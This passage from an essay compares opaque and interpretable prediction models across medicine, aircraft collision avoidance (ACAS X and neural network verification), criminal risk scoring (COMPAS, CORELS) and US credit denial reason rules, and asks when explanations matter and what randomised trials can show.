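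Knowledge of mechanisms was still useful after CAST, because a trial result on its own does not show which other drugs and patients it applies to. Both drugs slow the spread of electrical signals through the heart, and in damaged tissue this slowing can set off dangerous rhythms. This gave doctors a reason to avoid similar drugs in other patients with damaged hearts, including many who would not have qualified for the trial.

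### Models that change after their trial

One reply to London is that a model is less stable than a drug. A flecainide tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a model's performance depends on the recording equipment, the patients and the doctors who decide whom to test. The developer may also replace the model with a new version that has not been tested in a trial.

Even an unchanged network can become less useful in a new setting. In an earlier test, the network that Tsai and colleagues used flagged 72.4% of patients with a weak heart and 10.9% of the others. If p is the share of patients who have a weak heart, the share of flagged patients who have one is:

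0.724p / (0.724p + 0.109(1 − p))

If one patient in 20 has a weak heart, 26% of alerts are correct, but this falls to 6% if only one in 100 does. At the lower rate, doctors would see about 15 false alarms for every correct one, and might soon ignore the alerts.

Models differ from drugs only in degree here, since doctors also prescribe drugs to people unlike those in the trials. ECGs may be among the safer inputs, because hospitals record them in a fairly standard way and they do not contain doctors' orders, which misled Epic's first sepsis model. But Elhussain and colleagues name limited external validation as a common weakness of ECG studies. London sensibly proposes to keep auditing models after their introduction, but the need for such audits means that a single successful trial justifies less confidence in a model than in a drug.

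### Reasons that doctors owe patients

The philosopher Berman Chan objected in 2023 that doctors have a duty to explain a diagnosis or a treatment. Patients who understand the reasons are more likely to accept bad news and persist with an unpleasant treatment, and they can make an informed choice. Chan thinks an opaque model undermines all of this, however accurate it is.

Chan responds to the lithium example by arguing that doctors know why they are prescribing it. They may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but they know what condition the patient has, what kinds of people took part in the trials, and how often the drug worked. With an opaque model, they do not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

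This is a good argument against relying on a model just because it has a high AUROC. It is weaker when the model has been tested in its own randomised trial, because a doctor can then tell a patient what kind of people took part and how much the alerts helped, and doctors can say little more than that about lithium.

Chan also allows two exceptions, in which doctors may use an opaque model: if they can confirm its answer independently, or if a patient is so desperately ill that there is little to lose. EAGLE fits the first exception because an echocardiogram confirms or refutes the network's prediction, and the doctor can then explain the scan. So do the alerts for atrial fibrillation, which a doctor can check on the tracing itself. No such test exists for a warning that a patient may die, so the doctor has to examine the patient and look for a cause. The doctor can use any findings to explain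 the treatment that follows, but if the examination finds nothing, the doctor has only the warning and Chan's objection applies in full.

### Accuracy that doctors do not use

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard make a more practical objection. Patients benefit from what doctors do with a model's output, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better care than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse.

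Suppose 100 patients have weak hearts. An opaque model flags 90 of them, but doctors order scans for only half of those, so 45 get a diagnosis. A readable model flags only 80, but doctors order scans for 70% of those, so 56 get a diagnosis. These numbers are invented, but EAGLE and TRICORDER both show that doctors can leave much of a model's accuracy unused.

It is less clear that explanations would solve the problem. The clinicians in EAGLE complained mostly about timing, cost and irrelevant alerts, and the British practices about extra steps. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to receive the same ECG alerts with or without explanations, then compare how often they acted on correct and incorrect alerts.

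### Whether accuracy has to be traded away

London's argument matters most when the opaque model is more accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that developers usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In a 2019 paper she argued that they should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

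When an outcome is hard to predict, many different formulas do about equally well, and Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple enough to read. She also argues that readable models help developers notice errors in their data, and that correcting those errors can make the next model more accurate.

Her claim has the best support for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and test results. On the pneumonia data, for example, a model made of curves was at least as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with. Each column in such a table is already something a doctor understands, so a complex network may have little left to discover. A readable model isn't guaranteed to do as well on every table, and finding one can take considerable work.

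The claim has less support for raw signals and images. One voltage reading out of 60,000 means nothing by itself, so someone has to turn the tracing into readable features first, and any sign those features leave out is lost. Elhussain and colleagues include a model by Tison and colleagues that used interpretable ECG profiles and reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.94, depending on the disease. The upper end is similar to the network's 0.93 for a low ejection fraction, but the studies had different patients and targets, so the figures cannot show whether using readable features reduced performance.

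Rudin and her colleagues have also built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training examples. These were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at recognising bird species. A doctor using one could look at the matching examples, but might still have to guess whether the network had matched their shape, their texture or something else.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. London objects to giving up accuracy for a readable model, but his argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is equally accurate.

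### What a randomised trial leaves open

The Taiwanese trial is good evidence that the alert reduced deaths on average among those patients, with those doctors. This holds whether or not anyone understands the network. It does not follow that every kind of patient benefited, or that another hospital would get the same result.

An average benefit can hide harm to some patients. Suppose the alert lowers the risk of death by one percentage point for 90% of patients and raises it by two points for the other 10%, perhaps because it leads to risky treatment they do not need. The average is still a reduction of 0.7 points, the same as in Taiwan. With about 800 of the harmed patients in each arm, a comparison within that group would have a less than 50% chance of reaching statistical significance, and researchers would first have to know which group to examine. Inspecting the network might suggest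 one. If its scores depended heavily on signals from pacemakers, for example, researchers could check how patients with pacemakers had fared.

Other hospitals may have different patients or be less able to act on a warning. In Taiwan, patients with high-risk tracings received more intensive care, which a hospital with no free beds could not provide. The liver trial took place within one American health system, and about 96% of its patients were White, so its results may not apply to other populations.

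These trials also compared a network's alerts with usual care rather than with a readable model, so they do not show that the benefit required an opaque one. The Modified Early Warning Score would be a natural comparison in a hospital like those in Taiwan. Researchers could randomly assign patients to alerts from the network or from the score, set both to flag the same number of people, and count the deaths. Hospitals would have a strong reason to accept the network's opacity if it saved more lives, but if the results were equal, they could use the score, which any nurse can check by adding up the points.

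## Aircraft collision avoidance, credit and criminal justice compared

Pilots, judges and lenders also act on the output of models, and some have long done so without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs none. Whether medical models could also go without explanations depends on how similar medicine is to these fields. The fields can be compared by whether people understand the process being modeled, whether they can specify what they want from the model, whether they can test it for failures, and who deserves an explanation.

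### How a collision avoidance system chooses an instruction

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules, which assume that pilots will respond in a fixed way. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction and descended too, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but engineers had left this case out of the rules, even though they could read them.

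Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe a replacement called ACAS X. Its designers do not write the rules themselves. They write down how aircraft move and what they want to avoid, and a computer works out the best instruction for each situation:

1. The designers divide the possible positions and speeds of the two aircraft into as many as 10 million situations. For each situation and instruction, a model gives the probability of every situation that might follow, allowing for pilots who respond late.
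2. They assign a large cost to a near collision and small costs to alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.
3. The computer starts from the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This is called dynamic programming.
4. It stores the results in a table, which the system on the aircraft consults once a second.

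If V(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, the calculation at each step is:

V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here a is an instruction (or silence), c is its immediate penalty, and the sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 50 for an alert. If silence carries a 2% risk of a near collision, its expected penalty is 200. If telling the pilots to climb cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 50 + 10 = 60, so the system issues that instruction. If the risk with silence is only 0.4%, the expected penalty for silence is 40, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system stays silent.

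The first version of the table took about ten minutes to compute and filled 300 megabytes. It was too large to read entry by entry, so the designers plotted the best instruction in a simplified version, and one feature surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft were at nearly the same height, the best choice was sometimes to delay the alert. The designers could explain this from their model of the encounter. Waiting a few seconds shows which aircraft will end up above the other, and an early instruction might send a crew the wrong way. A doctor who sees a surprising curve in a machine learning model usually has no comparable model of the disease to explain it.

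### Testing in simulation

Engineers simulate near collisions because real ones are too rare to wait for. Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed radar records of more than 100,000 real encounters and generated others from statistical models of American air traffic. They also simulated particular procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, and deliberately difficult encounters. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40%.

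It did worse on parallel runways, where it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS. The designers had left parallel approaches out of the model they used to compute the table. A test revealed this gap in the specification without anyone having to explain the table. But the test worked because the engineers already knew that parallel approaches were a separate problem and had built a simulation for them.

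ACAS X has since grown into a family of systems. According to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, there are versions for airliners, helicopters and unmanned aircraft, and developers have run billions of hours of simulated flight.

### What researchers proved about the neural networks

The version for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft equipment, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in under three megabytes. Unlike the table, which has a finite number of entries, the networks accept any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so no number of simulations can cover every input.

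Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore tried to prove facts about an early prototype of these networks. Their algorithm searches a range of inputs for one that breaks a stated property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in that range. Each network has 300 hidden units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were positive, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. The algorithm instead repairs inconsistent values as it goes and splits the problem into cases only when it has to.

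| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
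| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

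The last failure was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and this tendency could outweigh "clear of conflict" even when the other aircraft was far away. So a person still had to decide whether the network or the written property was wrong. Katz and colleagues also caution that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its proofs are not strictly guaranteed.

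These properties all concern a single piece of advice, but a flight involves a long series, and each turn changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the whole sequence. They started from near collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the networks' advice could lead there from a safe distance. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft flying straight ahead.

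Bak and Tran usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near collision, just as the recorded angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, and they think the jump probably caused the failure. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only for limited speeds, such as 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft.

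Random simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these cases, because it produced only about one failure in 21 million encounters when the two aircraft started at different heights. These results come from a prototype, so they provide little evidence about the safety of the systems that aircraft carry. But they show that a model's advice can satisfy every property someone checked and still cause a collision when an aircraft follows it.

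### Does collision avoidance need no explanation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe systems like these as computing their output "without human intervention". That is true of the computation, and of an unmanned aircraft that carries out the advice automatically, but on an airliner the output is a spoken instruction such as "Climb, climb", which a pilot has to carry out. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, point out that uncertainty about whether pilots will comply makes the system harder to design. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, for example, one crew kept descending on a controller's instruction after the system had told them to climb.

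Pilots don't need a reason for each instruction from a collision avoidance system, because they have seconds to act and reading a reason would take up some of that time. But they need to trust the system in general, so its designers tried to avoid instructions that pilots might find confusing, such as a climb followed by a descent.

Doshi-Velez and Kim seem to be right that explanations are unnecessary in the cockpit. Their claim is less obviously right for the engineers, who drew plots of the table, puzzled over the delayed alerts and traced failures back to a jump in an angle. But the engineers could do this without looking inside a network, mainly because they could compare its advice with a good physical model of how aircraft move.

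### Why rearrest is a poor record of crime

Courts have no comparable model of why people commit crimes, but many American courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how to sentence people or whom to parole. The best-known score, COMPAS, rates defendants from 1 to 10. Its formula is a trade secret of its developer, now called equivant.

Courts want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but most crimes leave no record unless the police make an arrest. Researchers therefore usually use rearrest within two years as the label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. If the police catch 40% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 20% in the other, the records will show 80 rearrests in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and a test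 against the same records would confirm it. Rearrest is a proxy label, like the cost of care. People who did nothing wrong can also be rearrested, and the label is a poor measure for defendants whom a judge kept in jail, since they had less opportunity to be arrested.

The gap may be large. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, cites a figure that Black Americans are almost four times as likely as White Americans to be arrested for drug offences. Arrest figures alone cannot show how much of this difference comes from policing and how much from behaviour.

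Even with a perfect label, people would disagree about what a fair score is. Let p be the share of a group who are rearrested, s the share of those people whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who are rearrested. Then the share of people wrongly flagged, among those who are not rearrested, is:

s · p / (1 − p) · (1 − v) / v

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in each group, the score flagged 65% of those who reoffended, and 65% of those it flagged reoffended. A flag would then mean the same thing for both groups, but the score would wrongly flag 36% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the White ones. Unless the score is perfect, no formula can equalize both the error rates and the meaning of a flag while the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to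 choose which to equalize.

### Short rules that matched a secret score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had no presumed expertise. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, including age, sex and criminal record. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time. Someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would have been right about half the time.

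Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom worked for the federal courts' administrative office, object that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only relevant facts, learned after each answer whether they were right, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A judge has to sort through far more material and rarely finds out whether a prediction was right. This is a good objection to the comparison with people, but it doesn't affect Dressel and Farid's finding that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

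Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, went further and looked for the best possible short list of rules. The group included Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models can usually match opaque ones. Their program, CORELS, minimises:

share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules

A rule therefore has to correct at least 0.5% of the predictions to earn its place. The program discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them could beat the best list so far, and at the end it can certify that no better list exists among those it was allowed to build. For 6,907 defendants in Broward County, it typically produced this list:

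1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

These lists were right about 66.5% of held-out defendants, and COMPAS was right about 66.0%. The difference is smaller than the variation between test groups, so the two are best treated as equally accurate. That is a strong argument against paying for a secret formula, at least with these data.

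This is weaker evidence that the rules are good. The program produced ten lists from overlapping samples of the data, and about three of them had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would be high-risk under those lists and low-risk under the others. Each list gives a clear reason, but the reason a defendant hears depends on which sample happened to be used.

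None of the lists used race, even when the program could include it. They still wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones, much as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with 4.4 crimes on average against 2.6. Anyone can see that the list counts prior offences and can argue about whether it should. But the list does not show how far those records, or the label it predicts, reflect policing.

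### Later evidence, and the defendant's claim to a reason

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. They then tried three other sets of cases, and in all of them the algorithms did better than people. Some of the gaps in accuracy mean little. For example, COMPAS was about 89% accurate at predicting arrests for violent crime, but only 11% of those defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so predicting no arrests at all would give the same accuracy.

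Their rankings are more informative. In one state, participants received 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half they considered riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for an existing checklist and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. A formula can therefore be useful to a court, and extra information can improve it. But logistic regression is also a readable model, so these results give courts no reason to accept an opaque one.

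Courts rarely test risk scores in randomised trials. One exception is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether judges saw a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score changed their decisions little. Without such trials, courts have to rely more on examining the model and the label it was trained to predict.

A defendant also has a personal claim to a reason, because a mistake can lead to months in jail. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing despite its secret formula, so long as the score did not decide the sentence. Because the formula is secret, defendants can't tell which facts to check. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* warns that the score draws on up to 137 items from a questionnaire, so typing errors are likely. The company equivant replies in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of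 those items do not affect the risk score. If so, most errors are harmless, but a defendant who finds one can't tell whether it affected the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects a credit application to tell the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

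The official commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to identify why a points-based system rejected an applicant. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 70 points for income, 60 for existing debts and 50 for time in their job, and a rejected applicant gets 65, 25 and 45. The largest shortfall is for debts, so "existing debts" is the main reason. Under the commentary, the lender doesn't have to say why debts matter. It must also disclose the actual reason for a rejection even if that reason, such as the age of a car, may puzzle the applicant.

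A lender that scores applicants with a table of points can easily find the reasons for a refusal. With an opaque model, the lender needs a post-hoc method to find them, and two methods can produce different reasons for the same prediction. The applicant might then pay off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2023 circular that warned lenders against picking reasons from a sample form when those reasons did not fit, as Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) records. The withdrawals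 did not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from the law the circulars interpreted, but they left lenders with less guidance on how to comply.

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most important is that, under the new rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without enough justification. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree with the agency's reading of the Act.

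After the change, a rejected applicant still gets a reason and can use it to correct a mistake or improve a later application. But nobody can tell from a reason such as "existing debts" whether the model rejects too many people from one group. That requires comparing many applicants, and the CFPB has now removed one of the legal reasons for lenders to do it. Even if a lender audited its model thoroughly and found no bias, a rejected applicant could not learn from the audit what to do next.

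Lenders can define their goal more easily than courts can, because they want to know whether people will repay. They still have selective labels, since they see repayment only from people who got a loan.

### What carries over to medicine

Medicine doesn't have a single row in this comparison, because diseases differ so much.

| | Is the process understood? | Can people write down the goal? | Can they test for failures? | Who deserves a reason? |
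|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Aircraft motion well, pilots less so | Mostly | Yes, in simulation | Engineers and regulators more than pilots in flight |
| Criminal justice | Poorly | No, crime goes unrecorded and people dispute what is fair | Mainly against rearrest | Defendants and judges |
| Credit | Partly | Repayment yes, fairness less so | Mainly among people who got loans | Rejected applicants, by law |
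| Medicine | Depends on the disease | Survival yes, sepsis or medical need less so | Yes, if a trial is ethical and affordable | Patients and the doctors who treat them |

The biggest difference from aviation is that medicine usually lacks a good simulator. Engineers can simulate millions of aircraft collisions because they know how aircraft move. Nobody can simulate a patient with sepsis or Alzheimer's disease that well. Type 1 diabetes is one exception, because researchers understand glucose and insulin well enough to simulate patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted one such simulator in place of animal tests for automated insulin delivery. A simulator of a poorly understood disease would have the same gaps as the knowledge used to build it, much as the first ACAS X model left out parallel runways.

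Formal proofs might partly carry over to medicine. A developer could prove that a model never lowers its estimate of the risk of death when a patient's creatinine rises. But in the intensive care records, the recorded risk fell at very high creatinine levels, perhaps because those patients got dialysis. A model that fit these records accurately would violate that property, and someone would have to decide whether the model or the property was wrong, as with the 35 networks. Bak and Tran's result is also a warning for medicine, because a doctor's response to a prediction changes what happens to the patient. Checking predictions one at a time would not have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example.

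Medicine has an advantage over the courts because hospitals can randomly assign patients or doctors to receive a model's warnings and then compare death rates, as they did in Taiwan. It is therefore more reasonable to accept an opaque model in a hospital than in a courtroom, provided that someone has run the trial. If no one has, the courts' experience suggests trying a short, readable formula first, since the opaque model may be no better.

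Medicine could follow credit law in telling people the main reasons for a decision that goes against them, which it has mostly not tried. If the hospitals that used the health-cost algorithm had written to patients who missed out on extra care and given "low spending last year" as a reason, some very sick patients or their doctors might well have objected, and somebody might have questioned the label sooner. The reason would have been accurate, and useful because anyone can see that low spending is not the same as good health.

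A reason like "short DNA fragments" would be less useful. A rejected borrower can check whether the lender has the right debt figure, and knows roughly why debt matters. A patient could ask the laboratory to repeat the blood test, but neither the patient nor the doctor could say whether short fragments are a good reason to suspect Alzheimer's.
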